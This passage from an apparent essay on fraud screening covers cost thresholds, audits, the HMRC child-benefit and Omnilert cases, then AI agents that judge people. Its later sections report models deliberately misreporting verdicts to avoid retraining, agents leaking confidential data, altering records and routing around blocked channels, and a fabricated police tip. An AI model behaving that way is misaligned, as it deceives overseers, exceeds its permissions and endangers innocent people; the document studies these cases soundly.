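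Doubt about the model can also rule out a block. Suppose the honest refugee has a fraud score of 93%, but the bank's staff think there is a 30% chance that the model misreads newcomers' records and that, if it does, only 5% of people like her are fraudsters. Weighting the two possibilities lowers her estimated probability of fraud to about 67%. Blocking her would then have an expected cost of about £17, compared with £5 for a review. People who know where the training data came from have to estimate the 30%, because the model can't.

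A more cautious bank could clear people only if the highest plausible *p* is below 1%, and block them only if the lowest is above 90%. That protects it against a badly judged average, but it would have to review every member of a group it knows nothing about. Those reviews have an extra benefit, since what the bank learns about one newcomer helps it judge the next, while it would learn very little from another review of a long-settled customer.

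### Cheap checks first

The value of information is how much a check lowers the expected loss from the final decision. A check has no value if the bank would do the same thing whatever the result.

Suppose a bank has flagged 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom are fraudsters. A full investigation costs £30 per person and is always correct. Investigating everyone would cost £30,000, which is less than clearing them all (£50,000) or blocking them all (£45,000). But the bank could first ask for a document, at £2 per person. Say 80% of honest applicants can supply it, and 5% of fraudsters can supply a convincing fake.

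| | Honest | Fraudsters | Share who are fraudsters | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied the document | 720 | 5 | 0.7% | Clear |
| Did not | 180 | 95 | 35% | Investigate |

The total is now £12,750: £2,000 for the requests, £2,500 for five missed frauds and £8,250 for 275 investigations. The requests also spare 720 of the 900 honest applicants an investigation.

If 60% of fraudsters could fake the document, 7.7% of the people who supplied it would be fraudsters. That is above the 6% threshold for a £30 investigation, so the bank would still have to investigate everyone, and the request would have wasted their time.

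If the bank asks for a three-year-old utility bill, most of the 180 honest people without one will be newcomers. The bank should accept something they are likely to have, such as arrival papers it can verify with the government.

The UK tax authority, HMRC, showed what can happen when an agency skips a simple check. It pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who can lose it if they stay abroad too long. In 2024 it ran a pilot that used Home Office travel data to look for claimants who had left. Before opening an enquiry, staff checked HMRC's own payroll-tax records for signs that the claimant still had a job in Britain. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the check removed 12% of the matches, and those families kept receiving the benefit.

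HMRC dropped the payroll check when it expanded the scheme in August 2025. The government told the UK Parliament (2025) that the change was meant to streamline the process. HMRC then stopped payments to about 23,800 families. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that, as of March 2026, about 13,700 of these families had lost their payments wrongly, about 9,600 were ineligible and 500 cases remained open.

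The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* attributes much higher numbers of wrongful suspensions to the missing payroll check. That can't be the only cause unless the later matches were very different from those in the pilot. Removing 12% of the later matches would have spared about 2,900 families. The travel data also included flights that people had booked but never taken. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reported that some families in Northern Ireland had flown out of Belfast and come home through the Republic of Ireland, which made them look like emigrants. A payroll check would not have cleared self-employed or stay-at-home parents.

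The scheme still saved an estimated £60 million, and HMRC put the return at 14 to 1, according to the National Audit Office. But the auditors found that HMRC had not considered the effect on claimants. It could have asked families for evidence while continuing to pay them. HMRC would then have paid the 9,600 ineligible families for a few more weeks, but 13,700 others would have kept their income.

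### Separating a score from the authority to act

The thresholds above give the right action only if the probabilities are accurate. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, asks when a bank has enough evidence to let software act on its scores without a human. In Deng's framework, every case goes to an analyst by default. The bank may automate a band of scores, for example by approving every payment that scores below 0.04, only while recent evidence shows that errors in that band stay under a preset limit.

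The evidence comes from random audits. The bank picks perhaps 10% of cases by lottery and finds out the truth about each, including cases the software would have approved. Nobody's suspicions affect the choice, so the audits avoid the problem of selective labels. But the results can take weeks to arrive, and fraudsters may have changed their methods by then. The framework therefore adds a charge for age:

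upper limit on the audited error rate + *L* × average age of the audits ≤ permitted error rate

*L* is the largest rise in the error rate, per day or other period, that the bank assumes is possible. In one example from a set of online purchases, the bank allowed a fraud rate of up to 2% among automatic approvals. Audits had found 85 frauds in 6,643 low-scoring purchases, or 1.28%, with a statistical upper limit of 1.906%. With *L* set to zero, the bank could approve such purchases automatically. But the audits were 15 days old on average, so setting *L* to 0.01 percentage points a day would add 0.15 points and raise the upper limit to 2.06%, above the permitted 2%.

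Deng proves that a bank can't guarantee anything useful about current errors without an assumption of this kind. Nobody knows yet whether the payments that the software approves today are honest, so the evidence so far could be identical in a world where all of them are honest and a world where all of them are fraudulent. The software has the same data in both worlds, so it makes the same decisions and issues the same guarantee. Any guarantee of an error rate below 100% is therefore false in the second world.

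The proof is hardly an argument against automation, because banks don't expect all their customers to start committing fraud at once. But someone has to choose *L* and defend the choice. Deng simulated situations in which the true error rate was slightly above the limit. When *L* was set to zero although risk was changing, the framework wrongly authorised automation in up to 99.96% of trials. It did so in up to 61% with *L* at half the correct value, and in 4% with the correct value. Setting *L* 50% above the correct value almost eliminated these mistakes, but the framework then authorised only 1.2% of the safe cases, down from 29.5%.

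Deng tested the framework on three public datasets, with these average results:

| | Online purchases | European card payments | Bitcoin transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted fraud among automatic approvals | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Share of cases audited | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Cases automated, with *L* at zero | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Cases needing a human | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Actual fraud among automatic approvals | 1.38% | 0.013% | 1.93% |
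| Cases automated, with *L* at 2.5% of the limit per period | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |

The shares of automated and human cases add up to more than 100% because analysts also audit some of the automated ones. In a related test on the online purchases, analysts had to look at 27% of cases when the audit rate was 5%, 23% when it was 10% and 38% when it was 30%. At the 5% rate, audits provided too little evidence to automate much, and at 30% they used up the time that automation had saved.

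The high automation rates depend on assuming that fraud doesn't change. The last row shows how quickly they can fall if it does, although its figures aren't comparable across datasets, because a period is a day in the first and an hour in the second. The audits were also simulated, and Deng did not test whether the results were fair to different groups. Only the Bitcoin data ever justified automatic blocking, while the other two datasets justified automatic approval of some payments.

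### Audits for a rare group

The error rate in a score band is an average and can hide a much higher rate in a small group, so the bank needs separate evidence about that group.

As with the earlier test for false positives, showing with 95% confidence that the group's error rate is below 1% takes 299 audits without an error, because 299 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is below 5%. If the group makes up 0.5% of cases and the bank audits 5% of cases at random, only 1 case in 4,000 is both from the group and audited. The bank would have to process about 1.2 million cases to get 299 such audits.

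The 299 audits suffice only if they find no errors. A single error raises the requirement to 473 audits, or about 1.9 million cases. Even if the true error rate were 0.5%, half the permitted rate, the chance of finding no errors in 299 audits would be only 22%.

The evidence would also be old, because a bank with 100,000 cases a year would need 12 years to collect the audits, which would be about six years old on average. If the error rate could rise by 0.2 percentage points a year, the bank would have to allow for a rise of about 1.2 points. That exceeds the permitted 1%, so no number of audits spread over that period would be enough.

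If this bank audited every member of the group, it would need only about 60,000 cases, or seven months' work. It would audit 299 group members either way, but the faster schedule concentrates the checks on people who apply in those months. This is fair only if the audits are light and the bank then returns to its ordinary audit rate.

Meanwhile, the bank can approve applicants from the group with a low credit limit. If the low limit cuts the loss per missed fraud from £500 to £50, the bank can clear people without a review up to a fraud probability of 10%, instead of 1%. It can also use the scores to decide which applications an analyst looks at first, and start with the cheap checks.

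The bank should not let the software refuse members of the group automatically. Even if the bank would accept 5% of automatic refusals being wrong, it would need to audit 59 members marked for refusal by the software and find that all were fraudsters. If the software marked 1% of the group for refusal, the bank would again need about 1.2 million applications to find those 59, even if it audited every one of them. By then its analysts would have been reviewing all the proposed refusals for years, so the bank might as well let them continue.

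### When there seems to be no time

A school that may have a gunman outside can't wait a week for a document the way a bank can. When missing a threat could get people killed, even a very small probability justifies acting immediately. A case in Baltimore County, Maryland, showed how hard it is to decide what action to take.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a student named Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice, eating crisps. Software from the company Omnilert, which searches the school's camera footage for guns, flagged something in his hand. The students' lawsuit alleges that it put the probability of a gun at 90%, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?* Omnilert's own monitoring staff looked at the alert and forwarded it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times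 of what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrives |

Allen said police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, The Baltimore Banner reported that week. The officers found the crisp packet. According to the lawsuit, they also handcuffed and searched three of his friends.

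A week later, in *Gun-Toting Police Swarm, Handcuff Young Black Man*, Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that a human should have looked at the picture before police came. The school district's timeline, published the next day, shows that three officials had looked at it and judged it correctly. Cancelling the alert did not stop the escalation. The Baltimore Banner reported that Maryland's education inspector general found the principal had opened the alert from a text message, enlarged the image and not noticed the cancellation until after the police had cleared the grounds. Fifteen people had received the alert, and the inspector general recommended reviewing how many needed to.

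Reviewers checked the picture in two minutes at most, while the police took six minutes to arrive after the principal's report. Even if someone had called the police the moment the alert appeared, the reviewers would probably have finished before they arrived. In an emergency, then, a school can send for the police and check the alert at the same time, as long as it can still reach the officers on their way. If the alert turns out to be false, the school can easily call them off before they do something irreversible, such as pointing a gun at a teenager.

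The officers in this case were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. If they knew nothing else, they could not tell that the report came from a camera alert or that the alert had been cancelled. The *Omnilert* page of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes that dispatchers verify an alert's status before sending anyone, that cancellations appear automatically in the dispatch system, and that officers know when a call began with AI. These changes would take few resources, and the first would probably have prevented the stop.

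The police would also have needed to know how rarely such alerts are serious. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the software's initial detections, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the school district over two years required police. If both figures cover the same alerts, fewer than 1 in 2,500 detections required police. Some of the other alerts involved replica weapons, so they weren't all mistakes by the software. But a reported 90% probability of a gun clearly didn't measure how likely it was that police were needed.

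The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software considers objects and not a person's race. Allen's grandfather disagrees. The Dutch student-grant checks showed that this reason isn't enough to rule out bias, which would require comparing the software's errors between groups. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, and testing the software can't answer that.

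Schools can't solve the problem just by making the software less sensitive, because missing a real gun can do far more harm than a false alarm. Another lawsuit alleges that Omnilert failed to detect a handgun before a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025, though no court has ruled on that claim. The risk of missing a gun is a good reason to have someone check every alert, however doubtful, but that check still needs to happen before officers draw their guns.

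### People who imitate the unfamiliar

Exempting a group from flags would give fraudsters a reason to imitate it. Approving its members with a low credit limit is safer, but a limit of £50 per account won't deter a fraudster who can buy stolen identities cheaply and open fifty accounts.

Random audits help because a fraudster can't avoid them by studying the rules. If the bank audits 5% of applications, someone who makes fifty has a 92% chance of facing at least one audit. The bank can then look for other accounts that share a phone number, a device or a payment destination. It has to be careful with addresses, since honest refugees often share one.

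Audits reveal imitation much more slowly in a small group. If 50 members apply each month and the bank audits 5% of them, it will make two or three audits a month. If fraudsters imitating the group raise its fraud rate from 0.5% to 3%, those audits will find about one fraud every 13 months. Imitation can also begin suddenly, once word spreads that a certain kind of application gets through, so it is dangerous to assume that risk changes slowly.

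The best protection is a check that is easy for honest members of the group to pass and hard for imitators, such as confirming refugee status with the government. With such a check, a bank can offer newcomers an easier route without offering it to everyone who claims to be one.

### The burden of repeated checks

A small burden can become a large one if it falls repeatedly on the same people. With the costs used above, a review costs £5 and a wrongful block £50. An honest customer whom the bank reviews every month loses more in a year than she would from a single wrongful block, assuming she bears most of the cost of each review. The bank would not notice this if it weighed each decision separately, because each review would look worthwhile.

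Repeat reviews are also likely to be spread unevenly. If a random 5% of honest customers faced a review each month, about 54% would face none in a year and very few would face more than three. But a model that flags a refugee in January for her short credit file will probably flag her again in February for the same reason.

Families in the British child benefit scheme had to complete a 12-page form and supply supporting evidence, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*. One father said he didn't want to go through it every time the family left the country. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants, almost one for every enquiry, so the checks also burdened its staff.

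The simplest remedy is to record the result of the review. If the bank has confirmed that a customer arrived as a refugee last year, her short credit file should stop counting against her, and only a new fact should trigger another flag. The clearance shouldn't last forever, because some fraudsters behave well for months before committing fraud. A sudden request for a much larger loan, for example, would be a reason to look again.

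The bank can also count earlier reviews in the cost of the next one. If a third review in a year is twice as burdensome as the first, its cost rises from £5 to £10, and the bank should clear the customer at any fraud probability below 2% instead of 1%. The bank would miss slightly more fraud, but it could catch some of it with checks that take none of the customer's time, such as looking at records it already holds, as long as those records are accurate and the customer has agreed to their use or the law allows it.

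## AI agents that can refuse, report or block people

A bank can also give much of this work to an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. The fraud models described so far turn a fixed set of features into a score, and someone then decides what to do with it. An agent can read a customer's letters and payment notes, ask her questions and, if the bank allows it, freeze her account or report her.

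An AI agent could help a refugee who applies for a credit card. A fraud model's only input might be that her credit file is six months old, while an agent could ask why and would probably understand her answer. But if the agent misunderstood her, it could refuse her application and report her before a human had looked at the case.

### Verdicts without a fixed threshold

An agent usually has no numerical cut-off like the bank's 0.30. It might be instructed to "report serious concerns" and have to decide case by case what is serious. The bank can't make it more cautious by changing one number, and a small change to the instructions' wording may affect which people it flags.

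A model's verdict can also depend on how it expects the verdict to be used. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave language models 18 transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help run a surveillance system. They asked whether that model had followed the instruction, so the right answer was always no. When the prompt said that developers would use a "no" to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly in 74% of 90 attempts. When the prompt said they would use a "yes" this way instead, it answered wrongly in 3%.

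The researchers then let the models decline to answer. Opus 4.8 mostly declined, but still gave the wrong answer 17% of the time. Without that option, four models from other companies answered wrongly in only 1% to 14% of attempts. But the researchers had picked transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the results aren't a fair comparison of the companies.

A screening agent might go wrong in a similar way, although nobody in this experiment was under suspicion. It might play down real evidence if it expects a flag to lead to deportation, or exaggerate weak evidence if it expects a missed flag to lead to an attack. A bank can reduce this risk by asking narrow factual questions, such as whether the same people pay a customer every month, and leaving the consequences out of the prompt. Stricter definitions also cut the wrong answers of another model in the experiment,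 Claude Mythos Preview, from 86% to 7%, but it then gave no usable answer in 76% of cases, mostly because it refused.

### How AI companies treat users who look dangerous

AI companies screen their own users too. In August 2025 OpenAI said that when its systems detect someone planning to hurt others, they send the conversation to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may tell the police. At that time it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy.

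In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and considered contacting the Canadian police, but judged that the conversations did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent threat. The company later said that under its newer rules it would refer the same account to the police.

A lower threshold for reporting users may save lives, but it will also send the police to more innocent people. Suppose 10 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack, and reviewers mistakenly refer 1 in 100,000 of the others. The police would hear about roughly 1,000 harmless users and at most 10 attackers. The harmless users might include novelists and people whose slang or dark humour the reviewers didn't recognise. The police could still reasonably want all the referrals, provided they began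 with quiet checks rather than armed officers at the door.

Companies also restrict what a model will help with. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable is open to everyone but has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations with a beneficial purpose can apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes. Such checks let honest people show who they are, but they probably work better for a university laboratory than for a self-taught security researcher in a country whose institutions the company doesn't know.

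Users who can't see a restriction have no chance to explain themselves and may not know there is anything to appeal. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with hidden safeguards that made it less capable for people doing advanced AI development, such as work on training pipelines. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised after critics called this "secret sabotage".

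A company's appeal figures are a poor measure of its mistakes. If a company suspends 100,000 accounts, receives 5,000 appeals and restores 250 accounts, 5% of the appeals have succeeded. The share of suspensions that were wrongful could be much higher or lower, because many innocent users never appeal and the reviewers may repeat the original mistake. To estimate that share, the company would have to re-examine a random sample of all suspensions, including those that nobody contested.

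### What developers tell their models about reporting

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to refuse to help with serious wrongdoing, but generally not to report it to outsiders on their own initiative. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, lists preventing serious harm to users or others as one of its goals. But the rules that Lynch and colleagues quoted in summer 2026 barred a model from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", and gave whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples.

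OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec that October around five values, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents as a guide for situations that instructions don't cover. One is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Those affected could include a customer whom an agent is assessing as well as the bank that uses the agent. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the versions and finds the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old.

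Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that reporting severe misconduct without permission could be right in principle, but it tells Claude to basically rule this out for now because Anthropic doesn't think Claude's judgment is good enough. If Claude believes it should depart from what its users want, it should choose the most cautious option, such as raising a concern or declining to continue.

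The constitution's reasons apply especially to unfamiliar people. An agent often sees only part of the situation and can't ask a colleague who knows the family or the custom. Someone may also have planted the evidence. For example, anyone who can send a woman £1 can write "your share of the shipment" in the payment reference, which an agent reviewing her account will read.

Scale makes the problem worse. If a service handles 100 million conversations a day and its model wrongly reports one in a million, it will make 36,500 false reports a year. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If one copy misreads a custom, nine others will probably misread it too, so their agreement adds little evidence. A group of ten human reviewers may include someone who recognises the custom.

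*Whistle-Blowing Models*, an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, argues that false alarms will harm people who think creatively or differently and don't conform to what a model classifies as legal. This is plausible, but the article does not measure it. The law is also unsettled. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) notes that an EU directive protects human whistleblowers, but asks whether it also protects people who delegate reporting to software. The paper adds that liability for a wrongful report is still undecided.

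The argument against restraint is that an agent may be the only witness to preventable harm. A human accountant who found proof of a plan to poison a water supply would have a duty to tell someone, and it seems strange to build an AI accountant that notices more and tell it to keep quiet. Restraint is hardest to justify when the agent's employer is the wrongdoer, because raising a concern internally then only warns the people responsible.

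An agent that suspects a bank customer can alert the bank's own investigators, who can check its reasoning and are accountable for any report they send. Holding back from acting on its own therefore does little harm in ordinary screening, but much more in the rare case where lives are at risk and nobody inside the organisation can be trusted.

### Tests of agents that report without permission

Researchers began testing this behaviour after Anthropic disclosed in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted the authorities when a prompt told it to take initiative. Anthropic warned that such reporting could go wrong if an agent had incomplete or misleading information, and Dubach, in *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out*, calls this advice a good rule to follow. Within days the developer Theo Browne built SnitchBench, which tests whether models contact the FBI, the US drug regulator or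 the media when they see bad behaviour. Willison (2025), in *How often do LLMs snitch?*, recreated the test and observed that the problem was less specific to Claude than people had assumed.

In October 2025 Anthropic looked for the causes with Petri, a tool in which one AI model simulates a workplace for the tested model and another scores what happens. The tested model had a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and signs of wrongdoing were deep in the files. The researchers changed one feature of the scenario at a time.

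Reporting depended heavily on how much freedom the instructions gave the model, whether the organisation's leaders were involved and how bad the wrongdoing was. In the original story, the judging model's average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.1 and about 0.25 for GPT-5. GPT-5's score fell below 0.05 when its instructions no longer gave it freedom to act. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that Opus 4.1 reported in 80% of runs.

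The most worrying result for innocent people is that some models tried to report companies even when the story made clear that nobody was being harmed. In one story a company was releasing clean water into the sea, and in another the secret ingredient in a firm's sweets was sugar. Anthropic suggests that the models were following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm. If so, an honest person whose finances resemble the plot of a crime story is at risk of being reported, even if the details are harmless.

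Newer models seem more restrained. In one of the 2026 simulations by Lynch and colleagues, an agent at a fictional AI company discovered that a safety claim the company planned to announce was probably false. The claim was that the company's model withstood a certain attack with 150 examples, but it had failed at 15 in an older test. Managers told the agent to drop the matter. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times with each of 13 models and counted how often the agent itself sent confidential information outside the company without permission.

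| Models | Runs with an outside disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 | 1 of 20 each |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.6 | None |

That makes 9 disclosures in 260 runs, or about 3.5%. A model with no disclosures in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. The researchers searched for stories that would provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use could be far lower. The count also leaves out subtler actions. In an earlier version of the story, Claude Opus 4.5 found its own outside channels blocked, so it gave a nervous employee the evidence and helped her word a question for a chat channel that included safety researchers from other companies.

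In another simulation, a startup founder had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to hide this from his investors. GPT-5.5 altered company records for him in 13 of 20 runs, while DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20. But in one run, after the founder had told it to stop, GPT-5.5 used his laptop to warn the investors. Lynch and colleagues think GPT-5.5 should have refused to continue instead of altering the records or warning the investors, since the founder might have had an innocent explanation that it didn't know about.

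These stories test what an agent does when something really is wrong. A test of how agents treat the people discussed here would feature honest customers with unusual but lawful habits and count how often the agent accused them.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

An agent can also start an accusation when nobody has asked it to look for suspects. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the form to indicate that it might have information.

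*Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026) rightly calls this a fabricated eyewitness account.

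The case did not concern a misjudged person from an unrepresented group. The model wasn't screening anyone, and it named no suspect in the part of its message that Anthropic published. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

It did show how an agent can create evidence by accident. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms. A list of forbidden actions will always miss some, so it is safer to list the few actions an agent may take and block the rest. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

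The tip was so vague that, if it had reached a detective, it could have fit almost anyone who had been on that street. A false tip could also stay in police records and later become training data for a model, as the biased patrol records did. Police should therefore label tips that come from software, and should not count several tips from the same model as separate witnesses.

### When language itself looks suspicious

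An agent judges people largely by their words, so it can misread those who write differently from most of its training data. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that software trained to detect abusive posts was up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as it was other tweets. The human ratings used to train it had the same bias. When the researchers told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the raters were less likely to call it offensive, which suggests that context can prevent some of these errors.

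Later language models had a subtler form of the problem. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues asked several models to judge imaginary defendants based only on a short text unrelated to any crime. The models convicted 69% of those who wrote in African American English and 62% of those who wrote in standard American English.

Software that detects AI-written text has made a similar mistake with people writing in a second language. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as machine-made, but they made almost no such errors on essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors flagged predictable wording, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, the false positive rate fell to about 12%.

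All three studies tested software that is now old, so their error rates can't be applied to current models. Clumsy English has also probably become a weaker sign of fraud since then. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and "less obviously non-native". If criminals can fix their grammar for free, a rule that treats odd grammar as suspicious will increasingly catch honest people who wrote their own messages.

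A language model may be able to detect that a case doesn't fit its categories. *The "10th Juror"* (Miao, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that looks for biased sentences in Dutch government documents. Nine AI reviewers each check for one kind of bias, such as bias about migration or disability. If a sentence concerns some other group, the system creates an extra reviewer for that group. When the researchers removed each category in turn, the system's first guess identified the missing category 85% of the time.

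That is encouraging, but the underlying model had surely been trained on text about migration and disability. The researchers had removed those groups only from the panel of reviewers. A custom that few people have written about would be a harder test.

Asking an agent how sure it is may not help either. In 2023 Miao Xiong and colleagues found that language models mostly said they were 80% to 100% confident, whether or not they were right. A bank can check a current model by giving it cases with known outcomes from familiar and unfamiliar communities. If the model is right in 95% of the familiar cases and 75% of the unfamiliar ones, but says it is 90% confident in both, the bank should ignore its confidence in the unfamiliar cases and send them to a person.

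### A transfer from a savings circle

Suppose 12 friends run an informal savings circle. Every month, 11 of them pay £200 each to the twelfth, and they take turns receiving the £2,200. These circles exist in many countries, under names such as susu, tontine and hagbad, and give people a lump sum without a bank loan. One member collects the money. Ten payments of £200 reach her account within two days, she adds her own £200, and she sends it all to the person whose turn it is. To a bank, she looks like a money mule, someone who passes on stolen money for criminals.

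An agent reviewing the transfer should first list the innocent activities that could produce this pattern. A general language model has probably read about savings circles, which gives it an advantage over a fraud model trained only on the bank's records. The agent should then ask the customer an open question, such as "What are these payments for?", because a money mule who is asked whether she belongs to a savings circle can simply say yes.

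Next, it should ask who the members are, how much each pays, and who received the money last month. It can compare the answers with her account. In a real circle, the same people pay every month, the recipient changes, and each recipient pays in during the other months. Stolen money is more likely to come from a changing set of victims and go to people who never pay in.

Suppose 5% of customers with this pattern are mules and the rest belong to circles. The records show the rotation for 90% of established circles, but for only 2% of mules. If the agent finds the rotation, the chance that she is a mule falls from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 850. It should release the payment and record the explanation, so that next month's transfer doesn't set off the same flag. A criminal could imitate the rotation, but would have to keep a dozen accounts paying each other for months.

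If her account goes back years and shows no rotation, the chance rises to about 34%. But if she says the circle began this month, the missing history is very weak evidence, because a new circle couldn't have one. The chance stays near 5%, and the agent has no more records to check.

The agent should then hand the case to a human, preferably one who knows how such circles work and can speak to her or, with her permission, to another member. It should do so at once if her answers contradict the records, a sender has reported a theft, someone else seems to be controlling her, or it isn't sure it understood her language. The reviewer needs her original words as well as the bank records, because a summary may repeat the agent's misunderstanding.

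The agent should not freeze a customer's account or contact the police itself. In the UK, bank staff who suspect money laundering must tell the bank's nominated officer, who decides whether to report it to the National Crime Agency. Telling a customer about such a report can be a crime if it is likely to harm an investigation. So once the agent has passed on a suspicion, a human should decide what, if anything, it may still ask the customer.

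## What a flagged person can demand: individual judgment, corroboration and appeal

A bank that weighs costs may refuse an honest applicant because checking her case properly would cost more than wrongly refusing her. She could object that the bank's costs aren't the only thing that matters, and that anyone about to harm her should first consider her own case.

### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, turn this objection into a proposed legal right. Every rule learned from data is wrong about some people, and usually nobody can tell in advance who they are. A bank that knew which applicants its rule misjudged, for example, could correct the rule. So even when a rule is accurate on average, a decision-maker should not presume that it suits a particular person. Under the proposed right, the decision-maker may use the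 rule to justify harming someone only after taking due care to exclude the possibility that she is an exception, and must take more care when the possible harm is greater.

How much care is enough when judging a flagged person depends on harm, individualization and uncertainty. Harm is what the decision could do to her. Individualization is how much relevant information about her the rule takes into account, so a rule that uses age, address and occupation is more individualized than one that uses only age and address. Uncertainty includes both epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even with more data.

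A highly individualized rule can still be very uncertain, because each added detail about the refugee leaves fewer past cases like hers to learn from. Cen and Raghavan also imagine a rule that confines a baby for life if it predicts at birth that the baby will commit murder. Even if the rule used everything anyone could know about a newborn, whether the child later commits murder would depend too much on later events to justify the confinement.

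American courts apply a similar principle to the harshest sentences. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime. In 2012 it extended this reasoning to mandatory life sentences without parole for juveniles. It has allowed mandatory minimums for most lesser punishments, which fits the idea that the duty to judge people individually grows with the harm.

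A flagged person doesn't have to prove that the rule made an error, and often she couldn't. A defendant jailed because a model predicted that she would miss her court date can't show that she would have turned up, but she can show that the rule was unsuitable for deciding whether to jail her. Cen and Raghavan give the extreme example of a judge who sentences people by tossing a coin. The judge will be right about some of them but violates the rights of them all. But a bank that takes proper care can refuse an honest applicant by mistake and still respect her right.

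The right also doesn't forbid data-driven rules. A cursory look is enough when little harm is possible, and people can't overturn a decision just by claiming to be exceptions. Cen and Raghavan suggest a procedure modelled on US employment discrimination law. The applicant must first show that the bank neglected harm, individualization or uncertainty. The bank can respond that doing better would have taken significant resources or disproportionately harmed other people. The applicant can then win by identifying an alternative that avoids those problems.

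The bank's answer could be a serious loophole for unrepresented groups, because testing a model on a rare group is expensive and took more than a million applications in the earlier audit example. But the refugee could reply that the bank didn't need to test the model, since it could have confirmed her status with the government in a few minutes. A bigger weakness is that the proposal leaves open how to measure harm and how much confidence is enough, so a bank might comply just by adding a box for staff to tick.

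In practice, the proposal would mainly shift the burden of proof. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a six-year prison sentence for Eric Loomis, whose judge had consulted a risk score calculated by a secret method. The court reasoned partly that Loomis could have denied or explained the information behind his score. Cen and Raghavan object that this left him with an enormous burden, and that the tool's average accuracy didn't show that it suited his case. A chance to deny the information would help the refugee even less, because her credit file really is six months old and the bank's mistake is in what it infers from that.

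### The gatecrasher

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a similar problem in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). He imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. The organiser sues one spectator, with no evidence except these numbers. The chance that the man didn't pay is 50.1%, and a civil claimant normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Yet most people think the organiser should lose. If the numbers were enough, he could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, including those against the 499 who had paid.

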